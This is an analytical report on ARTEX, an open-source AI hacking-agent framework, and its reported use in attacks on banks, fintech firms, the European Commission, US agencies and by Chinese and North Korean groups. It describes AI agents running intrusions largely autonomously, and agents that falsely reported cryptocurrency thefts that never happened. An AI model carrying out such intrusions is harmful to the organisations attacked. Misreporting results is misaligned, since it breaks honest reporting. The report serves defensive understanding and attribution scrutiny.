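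Two days after CrowdStrike's report, the Korean security company Logpresso said it had found signs that the same suspect had been active in GodNet/Vitas, a Chinese group that takes payment to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Korea JoongAng Daily reported this alongside the man's denial. He says somebody stole his identity, and if so, the history Logpresso found could belong to the thief. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described the attacker as effective but not particularly sophisticated.

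Korean police opened a formal investigation on 6 October with 28 investigators. By then the authorities had traced 19 of the attacker's IP addresses to 12 countries, including the United States, Japan and Vietnam. Two days later the count had reached 28 addresses, and police said the attacker had used most of them to hide. An IP address locates a machine, and the person using it may be on a different continent. Police were still considering both a lone attacker and an organised group.

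iAfrica reported seven arrests in South Korea over attacks on more than 90 organisations, compared with about nine in the bank case. It is unclear whether any of the seven attacked the banks, so the arrests don't show whether CrowdStrike identified the right man. They could eventually produce better evidence than any internet scan, because a suspect's computer can link an ARTEX installation to a person. An arrest is still only an accusation, and a court would have to test that link.

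### Crafty Falcon in India

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned on 4 November about attacks on lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. It named the attackers Crafty Falcon. They used the victims' payment systems to send money out, often at weekends and on holidays, when fewer staff were watching. Before a large transfer, they tested the method by sending as little as one rupee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector*.

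Some victims had received a warning in October and fixed part of the problem, but the attackers returned and used the remaining gaps.

CERT-In's finance team examined incidents that victims had reported, so its findings rest on first-hand evidence. It identified four frameworks in the attacks: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. The public accounts do not specify what each one did, so ARTEX's role may have been large or small. The agency said the attackers produced many nearly identical scripts in quick succession, which points to AI-written code, but any of the four frameworks could have produced it. CERT-In may have more specific evidence, because The Indian Express' *CERT-In flags ‘Crafty Falcon’ AI hacking campaign targeting Indian fintech firms* reports that the agency gave companies technical details in unpublished advisories.

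The agency has not identified the people behind Crafty Falcon or said that a government supports them, according to Mint's *CERT-In flags China-Linked AI cyberattacks on Indian banks*. Despite its headline, the article links the attacks to China only through the tools.

Mint also describes a theft from two lenders in Mumbai, which lost about $2 million in more than 700 instant transfers on 8 and 9 October. The loss figure comes from a police complaint that Reuters saw. The method resembles Crafty Falcon's, and CERT-In issued its first warning on the second day of the theft, but Mint does not report that the agency blamed Crafty Falcon. If the connection is real, then unlike the operator in Check Point's study, whose wallet stayed empty, some attackers using these frameworks have stolen substantial sums.

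### The European Commission

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. It said nothing publicly until 19 November, when Politico reported the incident. That day its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed what he called an "AI generated cyber campaign" and said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool. He would not name the tool or say who was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026).

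Politico linked ARTEX to the attack on the European Commission, citing an anonymous EU official who said CERT-EU had identified it there, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. On 5 November, two weeks after the Commission detected the attack, CERT-EU said publicly that it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects and that this activity "highly likely" involved ARTEX. It did not name the Commission, but the Commission is one of those bodies. This makes Politico's report plausible, although no official has confirmed it on the record.

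TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* noted that nobody had confirmed who was responsible. A week later, in its article on Microsoft's findings, TechRadar wrote that an "ARTEX-powered assault" had forced the Commission to shut down Sysper, which staff use for pay information and leave, and MyPMO, which handles medical expenses. Regnier had said only that the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, without naming them. Some of the roughly ten days of disruption may therefore have been the Commission's own choice, though Politico reported that Sysper came back online and then crashed again.

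The Commission's statement about stolen data does not rule out a breach affecting some staff. Regnier said only that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff "as a whole". Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* left "as a whole" out of its quotation, which makes the denial look complete. The investigation was still under way when Regnier spoke.

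### The system shared by US intelligence agencies

On 24 November The New York Times reported a breach of a computer system that at least three US agencies use: the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite images and maps) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts use the system to study material such as social media posts, commercial databases and satellite pictures. It holds no classified information. The newspaper's anonymous sources believed the hackers had used ARTEX, according to Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*.

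The specialist publication Nextgov also reported that ARTEX was the suspected tool, and that hackers had recently used it in an intrusion at the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* repeats this but adds that it remains unclear how the CIA intrusion was carried out. Reports from two publications are stronger evidence than a report from one, but both may have spoken to the same officials.

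Experts told Nextgov that an intruder who could see analysts' searches might learn which countries and weapons interest American intelligence. Nobody has reported that the intruder read those searches.

In its first report, the Times described early signs that China might be involved, including the use of ARTEX itself. That is poor evidence, for the same reason as in Korea. On 4 December the newspaper reported that officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible. It also extended the suspicion to intrusions at the Agriculture Department and at the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. The phrase "more confident" leaves unclear how confident the officials are, and accounts of the article do not explain why their confidence grew.

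None of the agencies has publicly confirmed that ARTEX was used against it.

| Agency | System affected | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Shared analysis system | Declined to comment |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Shared analysis system | An official said critical work had not stopped |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Shared analysis system | Did not respond to the Times |
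| FBI | National Crime Information Center | Declined to comment to Reuters; President Trump appeared to acknowledge a breach |
| Agriculture Department | Several internal applications | An incident took them offline; the department did not respond to questions about ARTEX |

In an alert on 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks, including at federal civilian agencies. The alert named no victims and blamed no country, according to Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*. It makes the Times's account more believable but does not confirm any part of it. The FBI's earlier alert did not connect ARTEX to the breaches at US agencies.

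Microsoft has not tied any of its six named groups to the US case. It saw a China-aligned group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that this campaign does not show who broke into the government systems. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as politically motivated disinformation.

Some coverage made the intrusion sound more serious than the evidence supports. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, referred to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI". But an American official had told the Associated Press that the CIA case involved no classified information and that the agencies had resolved it.

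### Outages with other explanations

Several American computer systems failed for other reasons in November, and some articles mentioned those failures alongside ARTEX. For example, the National Security Agency lost its internal classified network for a day. Mint's *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach* mentions this outage alongside the CIA case, but also reports that officials and the businesses concerned said the recent disruptions were not cyberattacks.

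Other articles did not make clear whether the events they described were connected. *FBI raises alarm over global cyberattacks*, from the Albanian news site Albeu, covered the FBI's alert together with disruptions to banks, aviation and the NSA network, and a test of the national emergency alert system. The authorities had scheduled the test in advance and had announced no connection to the FBI's warning. Black Engineer began its article on ARTEX with a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage and quoted a commentator who said the same AI tool "shows up every time", but gave no evidence that ARTEX was involved in the outage.

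In early November, refrigerators and freezers warmed up at dozens of Belgian supermarkets, and shops had to throw food away. The Brussels Times included the failures in its report on the Commission, under a heading about a wave of cyber incidents. Investigators have not established what caused the failures or whether they are connected to similar ones at French supermarkets in October.

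## What is known about its use by Chinese and North Korean state groups?

Microsoft has described a campaign by only one of the state groups it says use ARTEX, the Chinese group Storm-0940. CrowdStrike has documented another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, in similar detail. Public reports show that the other groups, including both North Korean ones, adopted ARTEX, but give almost no information about what they did with it.

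On 25 November Microsoft wrote, as quoted by Help Net Security, that it had observed "both state-sponsored and financially motivated threat actors" integrating ARTEX into their tooling. It named six groups as examples, so there may be others, and it did not say that all six work for a state. Microsoft had already named two of them, Storm-0940 on 21 October and Storm-3358 on 6 November, although TechRadar presented all six as the first confirmed names of ARTEX users. The other four, Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, have the least published evidence of ARTEX use.

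### The six groups on Microsoft's list

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage group known mainly for breaking into telephone companies. In December 2024 the White House confirmed that the group had compromised at least eight in the United States. It stole call records, listened to the calls of selected people in government and politics, and got into the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI has since warned of victims in as many as 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*.

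Crystal Typhoon, also Chinese, first appeared in late 2023. According to TechRadar, it targets government networks and critical infrastructure, entering through firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network.

Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and Microsoft considers it aligned with the Chinese state. The group's main aim is to steal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

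Onyx Sleet is a North Korean group that Microsoft first observed in 2014. In 2024, Microsoft described it as a spying group that had also begun to seek money. In July of that year, the US Department of Justice indicted a person linked to it. Pearl Sleet is the least described of the six groups, and accounts of Microsoft's report give little more than its country.

Storm-3358 is a criminal group, so Microsoft's list contains five state groups, three Chinese and two North Korean. The summary of Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) calls Storm-3358 "financially motivated", which settles the disagreement in the press about its motive. The claim that the group is based in Cambodia also seems to come from Microsoft, since CafeF's *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng*, a Vietnamese article on the same report, attributes it to the company.

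| Group | Base and motive | What is public about its use of ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | China, espionage | A described campaign, with dates, targets and counts of attempts |
| Vapor Panda (CrowdStrike's name) | China, espionage | A described campaign, with the operator's instructions and nine confirmed victims |
| Storm-3358 | Cambodia, money | A described campaign, with no count of victims |
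| Salt Typhoon | China, espionage | Adoption only |
| Crystal Typhoon | China, espionage | Adoption only |
| Onyx Sleet | North Korea, espionage and money | Adoption only |
| Pearl Sleet | North Korea, motive not given | Adoption only |

### How ARTEX reached them

All of these groups could have downloaded ARTEX for free. Storm-0940 was using it in September, when Autumn-27's original was still on GitHub. Vapor Panda's first recorded use came after the original was withdrawn, when other people's copies, some of them translated, were still online.

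In press reports, Microsoft describes ARTEX's public release, its withdrawal and the surviving copies, but no purchase, theft or transfer to any of the groups. No one has published which copy any particular group installed, or when the North Korean groups obtained theirs. Chinese and North Korean groups' use of the same program is not evidence that they cooperate, since criminals in several countries use it too.

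On 16 October, ThreatBook, the Beijing firm that sells ARTEX Pro, identified the engineer behind the original project as the person in charge of its RedAgents product, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. Storm-0940 had been using the software for at least two weeks by then. The engineer's job at a Chinese security company does not show that the government commissioned the program or gave it to anyone.

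### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Microsoft's post of 21 October gives the fullest account of a state group using ARTEX. According to the post, Storm-0940 had used the software since September against hundreds of organisations, including defence contractors, government bodies, energy companies, chip makers and think tanks. ARTEX sped up network surveys, password guessing and the misuse of permissions that organisations grant to outside applications. Most of the attempts failed, but Microsoft said the group had gained lasting, high-level access to cloud systems at "many organizations", without giving a number.

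The best-known part of the campaign went through ConnectWise, an American IT company whose Cloud Backup application copies its customers' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace data. Customers had given the application standing permission to enter their tenants, which are each organisation's separate areas within a shared cloud service. Storm-0940 obtained the application's credentials and used ARTEX to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 of those tenants. The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) described these attempts as 2,250 breached companies. The news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants, but The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) found that Microsoft's post says "attempt to sign-in". The security company Huntress, which spotted the activity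 before Microsoft named the attacker, confirmed unauthorised entry at 162 tenants, or about 7% of 2,250. That is a minimum, because Huntress could confirm only the intrusions it had evidence of. According to Microsoft, a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers read or copied any data.

Microsoft, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes the group using ARTEX after the break-in at ConnectWise, when it already had unauthorised access and was moving on to the company's customers. Some reports overstate the tool's role in the break-in itself. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*, for example, begins by saying that the hackers used ARTEX to compromise the company. None of these accounts explains how Storm-0940 obtained the application's credentials. ARTEX may have helped, or someone may have stolen them by hand.

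Just before the ConnectWise attack became public, the same group tried the much cruder method of guessing passwords. Between 10 and 14 October, machines that Microsoft associates with Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, or about 460 attempts per account. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no successful sign-ins.

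The failures peaked at 2,900 a minute on 11 October. Microsoft gives the same rate for the ConnectWise sign-ins, even though the two attacks used different credentials against different targets. This may be a coincidence, both attacks may have hit the same technical limit, or Microsoft may have applied the peak from the password guessing to the whole campaign. The rate wasn't typical of the password guessing, because the group would have made all 151,000 guesses in under an hour at that speed, and it took five days.

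In a third set of events, Storm-0940 reached privileged access in under three hours. The password guessing can't have led to this access, since it produced no sign-in, but the two are often confused. Help Net Security, for example, mentions the 151,000 failures and the three hours in consecutive sentences, as though one had led to the other. Microsoft did not name the victims in the fast cases or say how many there were.

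Some of the access could outlast the original break-in because the agents changed the credentials of other applications inside customers' tenants and tried to alter the permissions of powerful accounts. In one case, according to @IT, an intruder gained privileged access in under three hours and then assigned the role of global administrator, which controls an entire tenant. Repairing the ConnectWise application would not reverse that change. Manny Rivelo, ConnectWise's chief executive, warned that each customer would have to review its own systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*.

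Republic World notes that Microsoft did not blame Storm-0940 for that month's ARTEX attacks on Korean banks or on about 80 Japanese businesses. In the Japanese case, investigators had reportedly found ARTEX on six overseas servers.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that Vapor Panda had used a single ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations over 11 days. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's list of targets, which included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, and American chip makers, defence companies and think tanks. In one European country, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency and the prime minister's office.

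These look like espionage targets. They differ sharply from the game accounts and cryptocurrency services in Check Point's databases, even though the software was the same.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of the organisations, where it installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return). CrowdStrike also saw password guessing against at least 12 others, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

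The Vanguard USA gives a much higher figure of about 140 compromised organisations, which comes from what CrowdStrike told CyberScoop rather than from CrowdStrike's report. CrowdStrike said that roughly 70% of the targets were either confirmed as compromised or showed evidence of a successful intrusion "with moderate confidence". The 140 is therefore an estimate that includes probable cases, while nine is the number of organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did once inside. If an attacker broke into an organisation's web server, found nothing of interest and left, that organisation would count towards the 140 but not the nine.

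A success rate near 70% would also be surprising given that most attempts in Storm-0940's campaign failed. The two companies may be counting different things. Microsoft's count includes more than 2,000 tenants that Storm-0940 seems to have targeted because they used the same backup application. Vapor Panda's operator had fewer targets and could attack each one in several ways.

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which this operator stepped in at decision points with orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". In an intrusion at a Greek government body, the operator also supplied the most useful material, a 2022 file taken from the organisation's mail server, containing authentication keys that nobody seems to have changed since. The agents used the keys to read staff mailboxes. They then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a May 2024 email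 leak, and settings they found in a sent message.

The agents did the technical work quickly, but they relied on secrets that someone had collected two and four years earlier. An established espionage group is more likely to have such an archive than a newcomer to hacking. Without those secrets, a criminal with the same software and goal might have found no way in.

CrowdStrike did not name the Greek organisation. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* identifies it in its headline as the foreign ministry. The article points to similarities between CrowdStrike's case and an attack on the ministry. Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority, had confirmed that a known Chinese group was behind that attack. This makes the match plausible, but the newspaper seems to have made the connection itself.

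Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters in South Korea that Vapor Panda had also targeted think tanks and other organisations concerned with Korean foreign policy, and that some of the attacks had succeeded. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that he would not name the organisations or describe the extent of the breaches. He said this campaign was separate from the attacks on Korean banks.

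Specialists disagree about how skilled the attackers were. Google's Rohit Nambiar called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", slang for people who run others' hacking tools without much skill, according to iTnews. Meyers described Vapor Panda as already sophisticated before it took up ARTEX. CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021 and had never seen it use AI tools before. The Greek case supports Meyers's view, although keeping stolen files for years shows patience and organisation more than technical ability.

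If CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's labels correspond at all, Vapor Panda is either Crystal Typhoon or a group that Microsoft didn't name. The other groups on Microsoft's list don't fit. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda's campaign was separate from Storm-0940's. Salt Typhoon already has a different CrowdStrike name, Operator Panda, and Storm-3358 is a criminal group.

### The groups known only to have adopted it

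Microsoft's November report mentioned three kinds of ARTEX campaign that the company had described in the preceding weeks: searches of public code for leaked secrets, supply-chain compromise, and scans of internet-facing systems for exploitable flaws. The supply-chain compromise was Storm-0940's attack through ConnectWise. The scanning matches the activity of Storm-3358, which CafeF says used ARTEX alongside conventional automated tools, mainly against financial institutions in Southeast Asia. The accounts of the searches for leaked secrets name no group.

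No published report describes a campaign in which the other four groups, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, used ARTEX. One of them could have been behind the searches, but no published evidence links any of them to those searches. Microsoft has not named any victims, dates or results for their use of ARTEX. It lists uses for all six groups together, so it is unclear which uses apply to Pearl Sleet.

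The public evidence of North Korean use consists of two names in a list. Chinese use is better documented, although headlines present the two countries side by side. Onyx Sleet's history makes adoption plausible. In 2024 Microsoft described it as a group with many tools of its own that regularly adds new functions to them, and a free framework would fit that habit. But the purpose is hard to infer from this history, because the group both spies and seeks money.

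Microsoft may well know more than it has published, since security companies often withhold details to protect victims or ongoing investigations. Its naming of the four groups deserves some weight for that reason, and because it has followed them for years and has no obvious reason to invent their use of a free tool. But the naming doesn't show how often the groups use ARTEX, how successfully, or against whom.

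### China's response and the limits of attribution

China denies involvement. After Microsoft's October post, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that the country "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law" and objected to "smears and attacks against China under the excuse of cybersecurity issues", according to NDTV Profit. Beijing normally responds to such accusations in similar terms, and the quoted passages do not address the evidence about ConnectWise. The accounts of Microsoft's November report quote no response from North Korea.

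The denial is weak evidence of innocence, because a government would issue one whether or not it was responsible. But outsiders cannot fully check the accusation. Microsoft runs the cloud service that Storm-0940 attacked, so it could see the sign-in attempts and the IP addresses they came from. It linked the password guessing to the ConnectWise attack partly because both used the same range of addresses. That overlap is good evidence that one operator was behind both, but it does not by itself show who the operator was or who gave the orders. The public has to rely on Microsoft's judgment for that.

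ConnectWise also said that a China state-aligned group "appears" to have been responsible, but its evidence included intelligence from Microsoft, so its conclusion is not independent. Huntress independently confirmed that the intrusions happened, but not who carried them out. CrowdStrike cites Storm-0940's campaign as a sign that ARTEX is spreading among Chinese groups, which suggests that it finds Microsoft's attribution credible, but it has not published its own evidence for that attribution.

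The evidence that Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet have used ARTEX depends on Microsoft, but other sources have described the groups themselves. The White House, the FBI and the Norwegian Police Security Service have all described Salt Typhoon or its intrusions, so Microsoft is not the only source for its existence or its link to China. The US Department of Justice has connected Onyx Sleet to a named person.

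Microsoft and CrowdStrike also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Four days after Microsoft named the six groups, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented one of the company's products as a way to turn an article about a threat into checks and repairs. CrowdStrike's advice on Vapor Panda recommends the kind of security software it sells, with its own Falcon product as the example. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with phrases like "machine speed", which help to sell automated defences. It is a weaker reason to doubt the attributions, because customers would need protection from ARTEX whoever was using it.

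Even a correct attribution may leave a group's relationship with the government unclear. Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "China state-aligned", which could cover anyone from intelligence officers to people who merely serve the state's interests, and has not said which kind its members are. ITPro reports that Norway's security service expects commercial contractors and people with no intelligence training to carry out more of China's operations. Some members of a "state group" may therefore be private employees who work for several clients.

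## Does ARTEX give attackers new abilities, or only more speed?

ARTEX gives attackers no new techniques, and Microsoft, Google and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agree on this. They disagree about how much it matters that software can now apply existing techniques faster, more cheaply and against far more targets. The published cases suggest that it matters a good deal, because some attackers can now attempt things they previously lacked the time or skill to try.

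### What each claim predicts

Microsoft's view of what AI gives attackers has hardly changed since before ARTEX existed. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, called AI a "force multiplier" that speeds up attackers while people keep control of goals and targets. Attackers then mostly used language models to produce text, code or media, such as fraudulent emails. By November, agents were carrying out attacks themselves, but Microsoft described ARTEX in similar terms, as a way for groups "to accelerate their existing workflows".

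If Microsoft is right, the defences that stop human intruders should also stop ARTEX. The NCSC supports this view, saying that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). However, the agency can only judge the attacks that somebody noticed.

Google's researchers call the adoption of these frameworks "a paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", according to Help Net Security. But Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, has said that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". He concludes that companies will have to use AI agents for defence or risk falling behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google and Microsoft describe much the same facts,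 but Google's account implies that there will be more victims and that defenders will respond too late.

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits Google's prediction. But investigators have been looking for ARTEX since the Korean bank attacks made it famous in October, so some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognizing it.

By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, said in a report of 25 November that ARTEX has let "low-resourced" criminals carry out complex chains of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This would mean that ARTEX has brought in new attackers as well as making existing ones busier. But "low-resourced" does not necessarily mean unskilled, since an expert working alone on a rented server also has few resources.

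The Korean case is some evidence for the Alliance's claim, because an attacker whom CrowdStrike considered effective but not particularly sophisticated got into seven financial firms. But the attacker also had Claude Code, and nobody knows what they could have done without ARTEX. A proper test would compare people of similar skill attacking the same targets with and without ARTEX, but nobody has published one.

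The NCSC says the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but also that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Martin attributes the uplift to agents that work quickly, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. The NCSC's two statements are compatible, because many people can obtain tools without having the patience or knowledge to use all of them well.

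Other AI products reduced the skill an attacker needs before ARTEX did. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* describes criminals with minimal technical expertise who used Claude to develop ransomware, which they sold for $400 to $1,200. They still needed a buyer who could get it into a victim's network, which is the part of the work ARTEX helps with.

### When speed changes the outcome

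An intruder succeeds by reaching the data before anyone notices and shuts off access. Suppose a human team would need forty hours and ARTEX's agents need four. Both would succeed against a company that takes five days to notice, as WorkOS did, and both would fail if the company's systems lock the stolen account within minutes. The extra speed changes the result only if the company takes between four and forty hours to respond. Companies that have security staff but nobody on duty at night or at weekends could easily fall into that range.

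The NCSC made a similar argument on 7 July, almost three weeks before Autumn-27 published ARTEX. It said AI had cut the time some activities take from weeks to minutes, making successful attacks more likely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

Attackers can also use the time they save to attack more targets. For example, an intruder working by hand might attack ten organisations a month and get into two. If agents used the same techniques on 200 organisations in a month and succeeded only a quarter as often, they would get into ten, five times as many.

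As Florian Roth argued, obscurity used to protect some of those victims. The NCSC agrees that agents can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated.

Speed also matters with security updates, because each update reveals something about the flaw it repairs. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google finds language models especially effective against flaws that already have a fix, since the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the old and new code and the release notes. A company that installs updates once a month gives such an attacker several weeks to exploit the flaw.

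Google also counted attacks on flaws that had no fix yet. These attacks averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. ARTEX is unlikely to explain the jump, even though August was its first full month online, because it mostly exploits simple and well-known weaknesses.

Defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers, because a company's own agent could stop the business by blocking the wrong account, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacle to automating defence is usually organisational rather than technical. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency wants organisations to start by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means having the agent advise a person. Chismon expects attacks to grow while autonomous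 defence "might struggle to keep up".

But some defences already work automatically, without AI. A website can limit how many requests a client makes per minute, and a login system can lock an account after a few wrong passwords. People still take a long time to investigate a break-in and repair the damage, so Hultquist's case for AI defence is stronger for those tasks than for blocking attacks. Google has a commercial interest in making that case.

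### What a skilled state group gains

Salt Typhoon was breaking into telephone companies well before ARTEX came out, so it did not need the framework to learn how. Computertrends says that ARTEX relieves experienced attackers of routine work and lets them try several ways into a target at once. It probably also lets them attack more targets, but this is an inference, because no source compares the size of Vapor Panda's and Storm-0940's ARTEX campaigns with that of their earlier campaigns.

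NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Extra speed may be less useful for spying than for theft. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), criminals prioritise speed, while espionage groups prioritise "extreme persistence". Some espionage groups hide in routers and similar devices, which typically lack the security software that monitors ordinary computers.

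A group that wants to read a ministry's email for two years gains little by getting in after four hours instead of four days, and the agents could expose the operation by attracting attention. ARTEX is therefore probably most useful to such a group for searching widely at the start, before it switches to quieter methods. Vapor Panda's campaign is consistent with this. The group searched widely with ARTEX but used a separate backdoor to keep its access.

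State groups may also benefit from ARTEX's popularity. Criminals use it too, so finding it does little to identify the attacker. No published source says that any group chose ARTEX for this reason.

With more break-ins, a spying operation may become limited by how many people it has to read what it steals. AI can help with that too. In March, Microsoft had already seen attackers using language models to summarise stolen data.

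### Noise, and how long it will last

The NCSC says the frameworks "trade stealth for speed". According to Help Net Security, they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. A careful human intruder might open three files on a server, but an agent may try every page, port and password it finds, and each attempt can leave a log entry.

Those entries help only if somebody reads them in time. A campaign that leaves many entries overall may also leave fairly few for each victim. A small firm among Storm-0940's 2,250 targets could see only the sign-in attempts at its own tenant, but Microsoft could see them across its whole cloud service. Large cloud providers therefore probably have a better chance of detecting such a campaign than the organisations they serve.

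Most of Microsoft's advice predates AI agents because the attacks are familiar. Infosecurity Magazine lists the main measures: find out which systems are open to the internet and fix the most dangerous first, limit how fast one client can send requests, restrict where web servers can connect, control access for people and programs, run security software on exposed servers, and protect the places that store passwords and keys. Decoys are less routine, but according to @IT, Microsoft found that they reduced attack traffic and detected agents accurately. One kind gives an agent false evidence of success so that it stops, which exploits the same weakness that led agents to report cryptocurrency thefts that never happened.

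The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be less noisy if they "prioritise stealth", and Google also expects stealth to increase. But much of the noise comes from the volume of requests, so a quieter framework would probably have to work more slowly or try fewer things. Spies might accept that, but criminals who depend on cheap, rapid attempts against hundreds of companies would lose more of the advantage.

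### If ARTEX had never been published

Attackers had handed most of an espionage operation to AI agents before ARTEX existed. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which Chinese hackers used Claude to find valuable systems, exploit their weaknesses and collect credentials. TechRadar reports that the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operations on their own and needed people fewer than seven times, for critical decisions. A single human decision about whom to attack may still matter more than thousands of automated requests. Vapor Panda's operator also stepped in at decision points a year later, so this division of labour predates ARTEX.

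In the second quarter of 2026, just before ARTEX's release, Google's incident responders investigated a smaller case. An attacker had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The article also describes a Chinese espionage group that tried to design its own automated testing framework with Google's Gemini model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets the group used.

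Attackers were already using other open-source frameworks as well. Google's findings, as reported by NTN24 and Black Engineer, and a warning about Crafty Falcon from the Indian agency CERT-In describe the main ones.

| Framework | Reported use by attackers |
|---|---|
| Cairn | Intrusion activity against American aerospace targets; attacks on Indian financial firms |
| PentAGI | Scans of organisations in Asia from late August to early October; attacks on Indian financial firms |
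| CyberStrikeAI | Experiments seen by Google; attacks on Indian financial firms |
| HexStrike AI | Experiments, and misuse in intrusions that Google investigated |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Infrawatch has found 8,105 machines running frameworks of this general kind. Check Point's count of 1,608 live ARTEX systems in early November is about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because each company used its own methods and the number of ARTEX servers was rising quickly. But it suggests that ARTEX is one of a larger supply of such tools, even though the NCSC calls it the framework currently getting the most attention.

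ARTEX still seems to have made some difference. CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before the group adopted ARTEX. A finished program with a web console may appeal to groups that would not build their own. Without ARTEX, some of them would probably have chosen Cairn or PentAGI, and others would have started later. Most likely, there would have been fewer attacks in the autumn of 2026, and the same kinds of attack would have come over the following months.

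The bigger change since 2025 is in who can stop a campaign. The hackers who used Claude depended on Anthropic, which could intervene. ARTEX's operators can switch models. Because exploit_agent also had connections to several models, no single company would have had that control even if ARTEX had never existed.

### Should anyone publish such tools?

The best argument for open release is that defenders need the same abilities. The NCSC counts penetration testing among the offensive techniques that organisations can automate for their own protection. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, ARTEMIS did better than nine of the ten human professionals. A charity or small business that can't afford a human tester could benefit from a free tool of that quality. WorkOS already uses ARTEX this way.

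Publishing a tool also lets defenders study it before they meet it in an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google has deployed rules for detecting ARTEX, and anyone can read ARTEX's code and write their own rules. By contrast, Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left exposed. If attackers switched from public frameworks to private ones, investigators would know less about their tools.

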